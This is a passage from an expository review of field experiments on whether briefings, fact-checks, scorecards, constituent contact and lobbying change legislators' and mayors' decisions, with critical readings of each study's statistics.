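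Between the first mailing and the election, PolitiFact or the news media questioned the accuracy of 1.3% of the warned legislators, compared with 2.8% of the others. The warned legislators did not seem to speak less or get less coverage. They may have disliked the letters, since only 21% returned an enclosed postcard confirming they had read one, compared with 34% of the placebo group.

The warnings contained no facts about the subjects legislators were debating, so any legislator who became more accurate must have already known which of her claims were doubtful or been able to find out. The placebo letters also signalled that somebody was watching, but they had no detectable effect, so being watched may matter only when the watcher can do harm. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge another possibility, that the warnings reminded legislators of a duty to be truthful.

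The evidence for any effect is fragile because few legislators got into trouble, only 5 of the 392 who received warnings and 22 of the other 777. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, gave a p-value of 0.028. This is the probability of a difference at least this large if the warnings did nothing. One more case among the warned legislators would have raised it to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The warnings had no significant effect on PolitiFact's ratings alone.

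A later experiment in Italy tested actual fact-checks instead of warnings. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, followed 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one member who had made a false statement the week before. Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, then published a fact-check of one of that member's false statements and tagged the member on Twitter. The researchers also advertised the fact-checks around the parliament building so that other members would know about them.

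The ten members who were singled out made fewer false statements afterwards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. The number of correct statements stayed about the same, although one would expect it to rise if the members were learning from honest mistakes. They made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of these were too vague to check. Members who had already had a bad fact-check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the rest, which would be surprising if the main effect was to teach them something.

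Ten politicians are too few for a firm conclusion. The researchers also always picked people who had just had a bad week, so some of them would have improved anyway. Mattozzi and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis as if they had picked other members from the same weekly pool. Those members also improved, by a little under half as much on average. The fact-checks therefore probably had an effect, but a smaller one than the main estimate.

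### Telling voters how politicians perform

An experiment in Uganda separated information from pressure more clearly, because politicians in both groups received the same training and assessment of their work. In *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections*, Grossman and Michelitch (2018) worked with ACODE, a Ugandan civil society organisation, and 408 politicians in 20 district governments. ACODE taught all the politicians about their legal duties and scored them every year out of 100. Monitoring schools, roads and other services counted for 45 points, and the rest depended on work such as attending council sessions and meeting constituents. ACODE presented every politician's score to colleagues, senior civil servants and party officials at district headquarters.

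For a randomly chosen group of councillors, ACODE also told voters about the scores. It held nearly 700 community meetings in 2013 and 2014, with about 40 people at each, and followed up with text messages. It explained what councillors are supposed to do and how the local councillor's score compared with others in the district. Before the meetings, only 9% of voters had heard anything about the scores, and 41% thought councillors had a legal duty to give people personal handouts.

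Politicians whose voters learned their scores performed better afterwards, but only in competitive constituencies. Better knowledge of their duties cannot explain the improvement, because the comparison group had the same training. Embarrassment in front of colleagues cannot explain it either, because colleagues saw the scores of both groups. The treated politicians did get extra reminders, since ACODE invited them to the meetings and texted them whenever it sent scores to voters, but reminders alone should have improved performance in safe seats too.

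The politicians were right to worry about voters. EGAP's *Regular and sustained information on incumbent performance improves electoral accountability* reports that publicity later helped high-scoring politicians win re-election and made low scorers less likely to win it. Some low scorers in party strongholds did not run again, and party leaders were less willing to nominate other low scorers.

Better performance did not improve schools or health centres, which depend on many other people in government. Politicians in competitive seats spread their constituency's existing budget over more projects, presumably to please more voters, but they did not win a larger budget. The model's fifth premise, that a changed decision becomes policy, failed here.

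Publicity can also backfire. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Malesky, Schuler and Tran published online profiles of randomly chosen delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, describing their performance in question sessions. The profiles had no effect on average, but delegates from provinces with high internet access, where more people could see them, participated less in the sessions. In a single-party state, a delegate who asks awkward questions in public may have more to fear from the party than from voters. The later Vietnamese experiments gave delegates citizens' views privately, and this led them to speak more.

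### How much missing facts can explain

None of these experiments can exactly separate the effect of facts from that of incentives, but learning new facts about policy seems to explain little of the change in behaviour. It explains none of the difference between the Ugandan groups and probably very little of the greater caution among American legislators. The effect of constituents' calls and emails is harder to attribute to either, because the legislators who received them may not have known that the bill existed and that some people wanted it, and they could also have learned this from a neutral reminder.

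These experiments are weaker evidence against the information deficit model than they may seem, because the researchers mostly set out to test pressure and gave officials few facts that could have changed their minds about a policy. The results suggest that pressure can work without such facts, but the experiments do not test the effect of the facts alone.

Officials may also need facts before they can respond to pressure. The Ugandan experiment could not test this, because ACODE trained every politician in it on their duties. Untrained politicians whose voters saw the scores might have responded to worried voters with more handouts.

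Officials can relieve pressure without making better decisions, a drawback that good information mostly avoids. The Italian politicians could escape the fact-checkers by being vague, and the Vietnamese delegates could escape attention by keeping quiet. Making officials afraid to talk about a difficult problem may do little to help them understand it.

The effect of constituents' phone calls on a legislator is a poor guide to what a policy brief from a researcher or think tank can achieve. The people who write briefs usually have no votes to withhold in her district, so a brief has to work mainly by informing her.

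## Briefing legislators on pending bills

Many American state legislators work part-time with few staff, so they often have to take a position on a bill knowing little more than its title. In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously passed a resolution, which a member had introduced as a prank, commending Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control". In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tells this story as an extreme case of a common problem and reports three experiments on whether legislators act differently when they learn more about the bills in front of them.

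### Why facts about a bill might win support for it

Zelizer relies on signalling models, in which a bill is a point on a scale of possible policies and each legislator has a favourite point. She likes a bill less the further it is from her favourite, and she dislikes uncertainty about where it is:

value of the bill = −(expected position − favourite position)² − variance

She signs in support of the bill if this value is above some threshold. Suppose her favourite position is 0.5, and she thinks the bill is equally likely to be at 0.5 or, if it contains an expensive clause she has heard about, at 0.9. The bill's expected position is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so its value to her is −(0.7 − 0.5)² − 0.04 = −0.08. If her threshold is −0.05, she does not sign. If she learns from a briefing that the clause is absent, the value rises to 0 and she signs. If she learns that it is present, the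 value falls to −0.16 and she still does not sign.

Zelizer infers that reducing uncertainty can only make a bill more attractive, but this holds only if the briefing leaves the expected position unchanged. In the example, the values after the two possible briefings average −0.08, the same as before. The briefing still raises the chance that the legislator signs from 0 to 50%, because she would not have signed without it. With a threshold of −0.10, she would have signed without a briefing, and the briefing would have cut the chance from 100% to 50%. Honest briefings should therefore increase support for bills that most legislators ignore and reduce it for bills that most sign without much thought.

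A source with an interest in the bill is less useful to a legislator than a neutral one. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill is worth its cost. If a neutral staffer recommends 90% of worthwhile bills and 20% of the others, a recommendation should raise her estimate to 82%. If a lobbyist recommends all the worthwhile bills and 95% of the others, a recommendation should raise it only to 51%. Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists may have more influence when legislators can verify their claims or deal with them repeatedly.

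Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them do more of what they wanted to do, by giving them information, political intelligence and labour, rather than trying to change minds. Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Democracy*, offer some support for this. They use campaign contributions as a proxy for contact and find that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts, and that lobbying has modest effects on votes. If Hall and Deardorff are right, an experiment that sends lobbyists to random legislators tests a kind of lobbying that lobbyists seldom choose to do.

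### Briefings from a caucus staffer

Zelizer interned in the lower house of a southern state for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. Information on the subject was probably scarce, since none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years earlier. Afterward, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no similar fall for other bills.

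The experiment covered 76 of the 99 members and 16 veterans' bills, or 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. Zelizer drew four bills at random for each legislator, met with the legislator to discuss them, and left a one-page report on each bill. One bill concerned students in military officer training, who could lose two semesters of a public scholarship because their courses counted towards a limit on credit hours. The report on this bill described the current law, the problem, the proposed exemption and its cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

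All 76 legislators agreed to meet. Zelizer briefed 74 in person, one by telephone, and the assistant of the last. By comparison, at most 11% of state legislators opened Kalla and Porter's dashboard of constituent opinion. A visit from someone who works in the building seems to get information to legislators much more reliably than an invitation to a website.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had discussed with Zelizer and 8.1% of those they had not. Adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4), which Zelizer describes as an increase of more than 60%. This amounts to about 16 extra signatures from 76 meetings.

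Comparing each legislator with herself removes differences between legislators, but it could exaggerate the effect of a briefing. If she will sign only so many veterans' bills, a briefing on one may lead her not to sign another. Zelizer's supplementary materials (2018) for a later paper include a check for this among legislators in single offices the following year. Those who got briefings signed 11% of the bills their briefings left out, while those who got no briefings signed 15%. With a standard error of 5.8 points, this gap could easily be due to chance. But it is nearly as large as the effect of a briefing, so the check doesn't rule out the problem.

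The briefings may also have worked as reminders that the bills existed. Zelizer doubts this because the effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points), which every legislator would have heard about, as for bills that did not (5.2 points). But a legislator can hear about a bill on the floor and still not think of signing it.

One badly drafted bill provides better evidence that legislators learned something. Its sponsor had admitted to a serious error, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. Among legislators Zelizer did not brief on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Those he briefed were 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it. If the briefings had only reminded legislators about the bill, support would have risen. The result also fits the prediction that briefings can reduce support for a bill most legislators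 support by default. But it comes from a single bill that Zelizer chose to highlight afterwards, and the standard errors are 12 and 9 points.

The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have opposed a sound bill because their briefing was outdated.

The briefings had the most effect on legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor, and little or none on those who rarely did. This pattern is clear only when Zelizer measures legislators' similarity to the sponsor by cosponsorships from the same session, which the briefings could have influenced. The pattern fits signalling models, and it also fits Hall and Deardorff's theory because the briefings mainly helped friendly legislators act on sympathies they already had. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the published version of the experiment, warns that better information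 could therefore increase polarisation.

### Learning from colleagues

Most members of this legislature shared offices, so a briefing for one could reach another. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Zelizer combined the first experiment with a second one from the following year and looked at legislators who got no briefing on a bill but whose officemate did. They were 3.5 percentage points more likely to cosponsor the bill than legislators in offices where nobody was briefed on it. A direct briefing added 4.5 points in the same analysis. The effect of an officemate's briefing appeared only for bills that reached the floor (8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for other bills), perhaps because legislators ask for advice when they have to vote.

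If a briefing is nearly 80% as effective on the officemate as on the legislator who receives it, its total effect is almost twice its effect on that legislator alone. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, concludes that changing one person's mind can lead others to follow. The evidence for this is uneven, with an estimated effect on officemates of 0.0 points (standard error 1.9) in the first year and 6.4 points (standard error 3.0) in the second. Legislators also chose their officemates, often friends from the same party, so the effect might not spread as well between other colleagues.

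Legislators whose officemates also got a briefing on the bill were 11.8 percentage points more likely to cosponsor it, which is more than the sum of the separate effects of briefing the legislator and briefing the officemate. This fits poorly with the information deficit model. If legislators only lacked the facts, hearing them a second time should add little. Repetition seems to have helped, or perhaps officemates who had both read about a bill were more likely to discuss it and cosponsor it together.

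Fong's *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (2020) studied a similar process without an experiment. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and change their positions when those colleagues do.

Zelizer's third experiment tested group discussion. Members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators each proposed at least two of their own bills, and a lottery picked one for each to present. Nine members attended, so the experiment compared nine chosen bills with 16 others. Cosponsorship by members of the other party rose by 4.4 percentage points from a base of 3.9%, while cosponsorship by the sponsor's own party did not change. Legislators may learn more from hearing about the other party's bills because they know least about them. But the presentations could include personal stories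 as well as information about the bill. One sponsor, who wanted first responders to carry a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, mentioned a brother-in-law who had died of an overdose.

Votes from the other party rose by 10 points, or by 35 points after adjustment for ideology. Neither figure is reliable, because only eight of the bills reached a vote. There was no sign that discussion helped bills become law, but with 25 bills the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

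The caucus also discussed a bill outside the experiment that would have required booster seats for children up to age 12. It passed both chambers, with most House Republicans in favour. Then Tea Party activists attacked it as government interference, and the legislature recalled it from the governor's desk and killed it. One Republican, who had become a cosponsor after the discussion, withdrew his name. The facts about booster seats had not changed, but legislators had learned of opposition among their voters that nobody had raised in the discussion.

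### The same facts from a staffer and an advocate

Camp and colleagues report four experiments on whether lobbyists can persuade legislators with this kind of information. The first is also the second-year experiment in Zelizer's work on officemates, so it should not count as separate evidence. It covered 16 veterans' bills and 81 members of the same southern chamber. A lottery assigned 29 members to the caucus staffer and 24 to an advocate, and each of these members was due to hear about four bills.

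The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, raised money for veterans and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He and the staffer gave the same information face to face, and both met most of the legislators on their lists.

| Source of briefing | Legislator–bill pairs | Cosponsored | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
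| None | 1,084 | 16.3% | – |
| Advocate | 96 | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Staffer | 116 | 26.7% | 4.0 (3.1) |

By chance, the lottery gave the staffer more than his share of two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this cuts his advantage over no briefing from 10.4 points to 4.0. Camp and colleagues still conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer, and suggest that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates.

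This experiment cannot support that conclusion by itself. The staffer's effect has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 10 points, so it may be zero. What matters for the claim about sources is the difference between the two messengers:

4.0 − (−1.2) = 5.2 points, with a standard error of about √(3.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.7

The interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 13 points. Even if the staffer were 5 points more persuasive, an experiment this precise would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Zelizer's analysis of the same experiment, which allows for information passing between officemates, estimates effects of 4.4 points for the staffer and 0.7 for the advocate, with even larger standard errors.

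The evidence that the staffer's effect differed from the advocate's is stronger when the previous year's briefings are included. The average of the staffer's effects in the two years, with more weight on the more precise estimate, is about 4.8 points, with a standard error of 1.5. That is 6 points above the advocate's effect, a gap that would seldom arise by chance. But the lottery did not decide which briefings took place in which year, and the bills were different.

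Even a reliable gap between the staffer and the advocate would show only that one man was more persuasive than the other. Camp and colleagues write that the same staffer gave the briefings in both years, and Zelizer writes that he was the staffer in the first year. The staffer may have been better at explaining bills, or better known in the legislature. Legislators may also have discounted the advocate because they expected him to praise any bill for veterans, as the example of the biased lobbyist suggests. To separate these explanations, researchers would need several staffers and several advocates, preferably including some who did not know what the experiment was testing.

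### Briefs by email, and support on Twitter

The other three experiments took place in a northeastern state with a full-time, well-staffed legislature. In two of them, a lobbyist for a private college asked every legislator in the experiment to tweet support for two state budget items, student aid and building grants. Each legislator also got a one-page report on one of the two items, chosen at random. One report said, for example, that the state had funded only half of the previous year's grant applications. In the third experiment, the president of a college trade association emailed roughly half of the legislators about student aid and asked them to tweet. He did not contact the rest.

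Very few legislators tweeted support. In the first of these experiments, 1.4% tweeted support for an item when they had the report and 2.9% when they did not. A year later, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. In the trade association's experiment, no one in either group tweeted.

These results rule out large effects on tweeting. In the first two experiments, the confidence intervals exclude increases of more than about 1 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the reports persuaded legislators. Suppose a report convinced 10% of legislators to back student aid, but only one supporter in 30 tweeted about it. The share of legislators tweeting would then rise by about a third of a percentage point, too little to detect in any legislature. Tweeting also takes some effort and uses up some of followers' attention, while committing a legislator to very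 little, so she could easily decide to vote for the aid without tweeting about it.

The trade association's result has a reported standard error of zero because none of the 96 legislators tweeted, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Camp and colleagues also looked for an effect of repeated contact. Legislators who had received the report on an item in both years tweeted half as often as those who had never received it, but this is a difference between one tweet and two.

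The first two of these experiments also test only what a page of facts adds to a request, not the effect of lobbying as a whole, because the lobbyist contacted everyone. Adding the facts seems to have had no effect that was visible on Twitter.

### Lobbying over a meal

Another experiment found large effects on social media posts. For *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm in California that asked a random third of state legislators for a meeting in their offices, asked another third for a meeting in a restaurant, and did not contact the rest. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a policy and to post about their support online.

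The researchers report in *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, their summary in Good Authority, that legislators in the restaurant group were more than 25 percentage points more likely to do so than those in either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues give the effect as 12 points. The larger figure may be the effect on legislators who actually met the lobbyist, and the smaller one an intent-to-treat effect. But that would mean uptake was only about half, and the researchers describe it as quite high. California has 120 legislators, so the gap between the groups was about five to ten people. One of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner at K Street Consulting.

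The lobbyist made the same request in both places, so a lack of facts does not explain why it worked only in the restaurant. The researchers suggest that people are in a better mood over a meal and that legislators face fewer interruptions away from the office. Fewer interruptions might help a legislator take in the information, which would be compatible with the deficit model. A free dinner might also make her feel she owes the lobbyist a favour. Repeating the experiment with a quiet meeting room and no food would help distinguish these explanations.

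Like Zelizer's briefings, the meals were least effective with legislators who disagreed with the group. The office meetings were apparently no more effective than no contact, which fits Camp and colleagues' null results and Yan's finding that phone calls from an interest group's staff did not increase support.

### Why the lobbyists' briefs may have failed

Camp and colleagues consider several reasons for their null results and reject most of them because no single reason fits all four experiments. But the null results may have different causes. Three of the experiments relied on email and used tweets as the outcome, so one shared weakness could explain all three results. The other experiment involved only one advocate and 24 legislators.

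Some legislators probably never saw the emails. Several offices replied, but many replies were form letters thanking the lobbyist for sharing his views. In the trade association's case, dozens of colleges were already lobbying on student aid, so one more email could have added little. The briefs may also have raised support among some legislators and lowered it among others, leaving no change on average. Camp and colleagues argue more generally that party leaders, journalists, voters and lobbyists cannot all have large and consistent effects on the same decision, so legislators have to ignore most appeals most of the time.

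They also suggest that the lobbyists, who sent their information when the content of the bills was largely settled, might have had more influence on drafting or on amendments in committee. Lateness cannot explain why the advocate did worse than the staffer, if he really did, since both briefed legislators on the same bills in the same session. Late information also seems to have worked in New Mexico and Vietnam, where legislators learned their constituents' views shortly before a vote or debate. Perhaps a late brief can still affect whether a legislator supports a bill, but only an early one can affect its content. None of these experiments recruited legislators before the drafting, so they cannot show whether early briefs work better.

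The experiments also left out some of the legislators lobbyists most want to reach. The college's lobbyist needed to contact certain party leaders regardless of the lottery result, so the researchers excluded them. The trade association's experiment also excluded holders of key committee posts. Those legislators have the most control over what goes into a bill and whether it reaches a vote.

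## Use of research told apart from a changed decision

Experiments on pending bills measure a briefing's effect by what legislators then sign or vote for. Organisations that send research to officials more often ask whether officials "use" it. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) distinguish three kinds of use in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. In instrumental use, research directly informs a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials think about a problem or its solutions. In tactical use, officials cite it to defend or attack an existing proposal.

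Suppose a state senator reads a study finding that regular nurse visits to new parents reduce child abuse. If she had planned to fund parenting classes and moves the money to nurse visits, her use of the study is instrumental. If she had seen child abuse as a matter for the police and now sees it partly as a health problem, her use is conceptual, even if she changes none of her bills this year. If she was already sponsoring a bill on nurse visits and quotes the study in a speech, her use is tactical.

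Only the instrumental case involves a changed decision, which is the information deficit model's fourth premise. But the senator could put the same sentence about the study in a press release in all three cases, so counting citations can't tell them apart. Other measures could:

- To detect instrumental use, researchers can compare the votes, budgets or bills of officials who randomly received the study with those of officials who did not.
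- To detect conceptual use, they can ask both groups what causes the problem and what might solve it.
- To detect tactical use, they can randomly send officials a study that supports their known position or one that contradicts it. If officials cite mainly the friendly study and neither study changes their votes, the use is tactical.

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang report partisan differences in how documents from Congress and think tanks cite science. Tactical use of research would produce such differences, but so would the parties working on different subjects.

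### A trial in the US Congress

Crowley and colleagues tested a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, run from Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), on congressional offices that work on child and family policy. It has seven steps:

1. Programme staff ask offices about their policy goals.
2. They recruit researchers with matching expertise.
3. They train the researchers to work with legislators, including on the rules about lobbying.
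4. They interview the offices again about what they need soon.
5. Researchers and congressional staff meet.
6. Right after the meeting, the group agrees on next steps, a timeline and who will follow up.
7. The researchers keep helping, for example with summaries, testimony or comments on draft bills.

In 2019, a lottery assigned 96 offices and 226 researchers, all of whom had agreed to take part, to the programme or to a comparison group. Comparison offices received publicly available research materials, and comparison researchers received standard training materials. The trial therefore tests what personal help adds to written information, among offices willing to accept help.

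About six months later, staff in offices with the programme valued conceptual use of research 7% more than staff in the comparison offices (p = 0.04). The two groups did not detectably differ in how much they valued instrumental or tactical use. If the programme had no effect, at least one of three independent comparisons would have a p-value this low about 12% of the time. Some staff may have given more favourable answers because they had just received free help from researchers.

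Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained research language. The programme made no difference to whether an office introduced a bill on children and families, but 23% more of the offices with the programme introduced at least one with research language. Crowley and colleagues do not specify whether that means 23 percentage points or a 23% increase. Their percentages fit a total of 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap of 23 points would be about 35 offices against 25, which is statistically significant. A 23% increase would be a gap of only about 14 points, which is not. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), by Crowley and Scott, describes the result as significant, so the gap was probably 23 points, or about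 ten offices. Penn State announced the result as over 20% more bills, which is a different claim, because one office can introduce many bills.

Research language in a bill can reflect a real decision, such as a clause that redirects money by limiting funding to home-visiting programmes with strong evidence. But the coders also counted bills that called for new studies, and a legislator may call for a study to put off a decision. The programme's researchers could also suggest wording, so an office may have added their phrases to a bill it would have introduced anyway. In a better test, researchers would ask offices to describe their planned bills before the lottery. Coders who did not know which offices got help could then judge whether the final bills differed in substance from the plans.

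The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) states that "use does not equal impact". Crowley and Scott point out that in a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health, those that explicitly cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. This is weak evidence that the citations helped, because bills with a serious chance of passing probably get more careful drafting, and longer bills have more room for citations.

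In *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use*, Penn State has registered a larger trial of the programme, which randomises 30 states.

### Seventy-five emails during the pandemic

Arranging meetings takes a lot of staff time, so the Penn State group also tested a less labor-intensive approach, the SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement (SCOPE). Researchers write one- or two-page fact sheets on questions legislative staff have raised and email them to legislators under their own names. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to get up to 75 of these emails in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Another 1,016 got none.

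The outcome was the number of social media posts about COVID-19 that contained any of about 200 research phrases. Scott and colleagues estimate that the emails raised this number by 24% (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%), or 789 extra posts, which is about one for every four legislators over 16 months. The estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for the 70% of legislators who had no such posts. The simple difference between the averages, 1.59 posts against 1.36, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

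Nearly all of the difference in averages comes from phrases about concepts such as risk factors and health disparities. The fact sheets may have given legislators a new way of thinking about the pandemic, or only new vocabulary. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate. Legislators who got the emails also wrote 69% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge, perhaps because they felt enough research already existed. In the congressional trial, a bill that called for new studies counted as a success, so the two trials partly conflict on what research use looks like.

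Scott and colleagues' results do not include opening rates, so it is unclear how many legislators saw the fact sheets. Each mailing led to about two substantial contacts, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. This is a tiny share of the mailing list, but it may be enough to justify sending one email.

### Local figures and costs

In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) measured email opening rates in a trial covering most of the country's state legislators. A university researcher sent two emails about child maltreatment and other harmful childhood experiences, each with a link to a one-page policy brief. The researchers randomly assigned whole states to one of three versions, which differed in the subject line, the email and the brief. The first email reached 6,509 legislators.

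| Version | Opened first email | Clicked on brief | Opened second email | Clicked on brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National figures | 18.5% | 2.9% | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| State figures | 14.9% | 3.2% | 16.1% | 2.8% |
| State figures and costs to the state | 22.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 2.1% |

Mentioning costs seems to have raised email opening rates, but not the share of legislators who went on to the brief. Purtle and colleagues attribute the higher opening rates to the words "economic impact" in the subject line, because legislators see that first. Only 16 legislators asked for a consultation after the first email and 22 after the second, with no clear differences between versions.

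Even the effect on opening is uncertain. Randomising whole states prevented spillover between colleagues, but it left only 50 units to compare, and legislators in the same state behaved alike. This may be partly because colleagues in a legislature often share an email server, and some servers block the invisible image that the researchers used to detect opening. When the analysis allowed for similarities within states, the odds of opening the first email were 21% higher with costs than with national figures, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 166% higher.

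The results also differed by party. Among Democrats, 28.4% opened the version of the first email with costs, and 19.3% opened the version with national figures. Among Republicans, the rates were 17.4% and 17.8%, and the version with state figures but no costs had the lowest rate, at 11.3%. The difference was a surprise because Republican legislators in an earlier survey had valued economic evidence more than Democrats had. What officials say they want in a brief may be a poor guide to what they open, though the party results also depend on which states got which version.

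### What people believed after reading a brief

Neither email trial included questions about what legislators believed. Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) did ask their readers what they believed, in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, an early trial with participants from many countries. They invited over 75,000 people, mostly subscribers to newsletters about development research, and 807 signed up. About 60% worked for aid agencies or charities and 20% were academics, so the trial is only indirect evidence about officials.

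The brief summarised a review of whether farming programmes improve children's nutrition, which had found little good evidence either way. One group received a basic three-page version. Two others also received an opinion piece, credited in one group to Lawrence Haddad, a well-known expert, and in the other to an unnamed researcher. A comparison group received a brief on a different subject. This trial has no opening rates either, but 51% of participants answered the questionnaire right after the brief and 29% answered another three months later.

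The brief was better at helping readers form an opinion than at changing one they already had. It raised the share of readers with a view on the strength of the evidence by 27 percentage points for crops bred to be more nutritious and by 17 points for home gardens. Readers who formed their first opinion about home gardens gave the evidence an average rating of 2.0 on a four-point scale, which matched Beynon and colleagues' reading of the review. Those who already had an opinion lowered their average rating only from 2.9 to 2.6. Readers with the most favourable initial views found the brief more convincing than others did, even though it contradicted them.

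The brief's effect on average ratings is less clear. The main analysis found no significant effect, but analyzing each version separately showed drops of 0.4 to 0.7 points for the more nutritious crops. The three versions did not differ detectably in their effects on beliefs. Some evidence suggested that readers of Haddad's opinion piece were more likely to pass the brief on.

A week later, people who had received the brief were no more likely than the comparison group to say that they had changed a policy or practice. The researchers relied on participants' own reports. To check for exaggeration, they asked whether participants knew of an invented expert named Anthony Sturman, and only about 5% said yes. The brief may not have been a fair test, because it reported that the evidence was inconclusive, which gives a reader little to act on.

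### Features that raise uptake

Showing that an email is meant for its recipient seems to help more than including local statistics. *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* summarises four trials that the Penn State group ran during the pandemic with state legislators and with state and federal staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line often helped, as did writing to members of the relevant committee. Figures on how common a problem was locally mostly did not help, which fits Purtle and colleagues' results.

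*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five Penn State trials with state and federal policymakers who had already shown an interest in substance use. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. In two of them, more recipients clicked on the fact sheet when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. In later trials, stories about somebody else reduced opens, replies and clicks. Brennen gives no rates, so the size of these effects is unclear. One of the researchers suggests that second-hand stories seem inauthentic. That could explain the drop in clicks, but it could explain the drop in opens only if recipients saw part of the story in the subject line or a preview.

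*Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* describes a trial in Canada's Northwest Territories in which researchers added personal stories to invitations to a briefing. Attendance was, if anything, lower with the stories. Severe floods during the study kept some elected officials busy with evacuations, so the stories may not have lowered attendance.

Once officials are reading a study, the size of the reported effect matters most. In The People Lab's survey experiment, local policymakers were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable political conditions added 8.9 points and a low cost added 5.7. Evidence from a randomised experiment instead of a focus group added only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Policymakers also rated the same research methods as more trustworthy when the effect was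 large.

The wording of the effect also mattered. If a programme raises the share of tenants who keep their homes from 10% to 15%, a brief can call this an increase of 5 percentage points or of 50%. Participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. An honest brief would give both numbers, even if that makes it less persuasive. Only 0.7% of the people The People Lab contacted took part, and they may care more about research than most of their colleagues.

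How a brief is delivered probably matters more than any of these features. About 3% of legislators clicked through to Purtle and colleagues' brief, whereas all 76 legislators in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* agreed to an in-person briefing.

### Following readers to a vote

None of these trials of briefs and emails measured how its readers voted. The congressional trial came closest by examining the bills that offices introduced. *Testing science communication strategies and impact among policymakers during a national crisis*, the Penn State group's plan for its pandemic emails, included research use in bills and public statements, but the SCOPE trial reports only social media posts.

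Votes are public, so the main obstacle to learning whether a policy brief changes them is that few legislators read it. Suppose researchers email a brief to half of 6,500 state legislators, all of whom will soon vote on similar bills, and that half would vote yes anyway. Ignoring similarities among legislators from the same state, the researchers could reliably detect an intent-to-treat effect of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 33 points in a chamber of 70 members. But if only 3% of those emailed click on the brief and it affects nobody else, an overall effect of 3.5 points would require an effect of well over 100 points on those readers, which is impossible. Researchers therefore need to get far more legislators to read the brief, probably by delivering it in person.

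## Telling executives which policies work

A legislator who changes her mind changes the outcome only if her vote is decisive. On a council of seven where each of the other six members is equally likely to vote yes or no, there is a 31% chance that they split three to three and her vote decides. In a chamber of 99, the same assumption gives a chance of about 8%, and if one party has a safe majority the chance is close to zero. A mayor who can introduce a programme on her own authority doesn't need anyone else's vote, although her staff still have to carry it out.

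Mayors also suit experiments better than legislators do. Each governs a separate place, which probably limits spillover, and a researcher can ask years later whether the policy is in force. There are far more mayors than legislators. Brazil alone has 5,570 municipalities, each with a directly elected mayor.

### Tax reminders in Brazil

Hjort and colleagues ran their experiment at a convention in Brasília in October and November 2016, shortly before Brazil's mayors began new four-year terms. The National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association that trains local governments and lobbies for them, holds the convention after every municipal election. The experiment covered 1,818 attending mayors from municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 people.

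The policy was a letter reminding people to pay their taxes. Trials in several countries had found that such letters work. In Peru, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%, and a version that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

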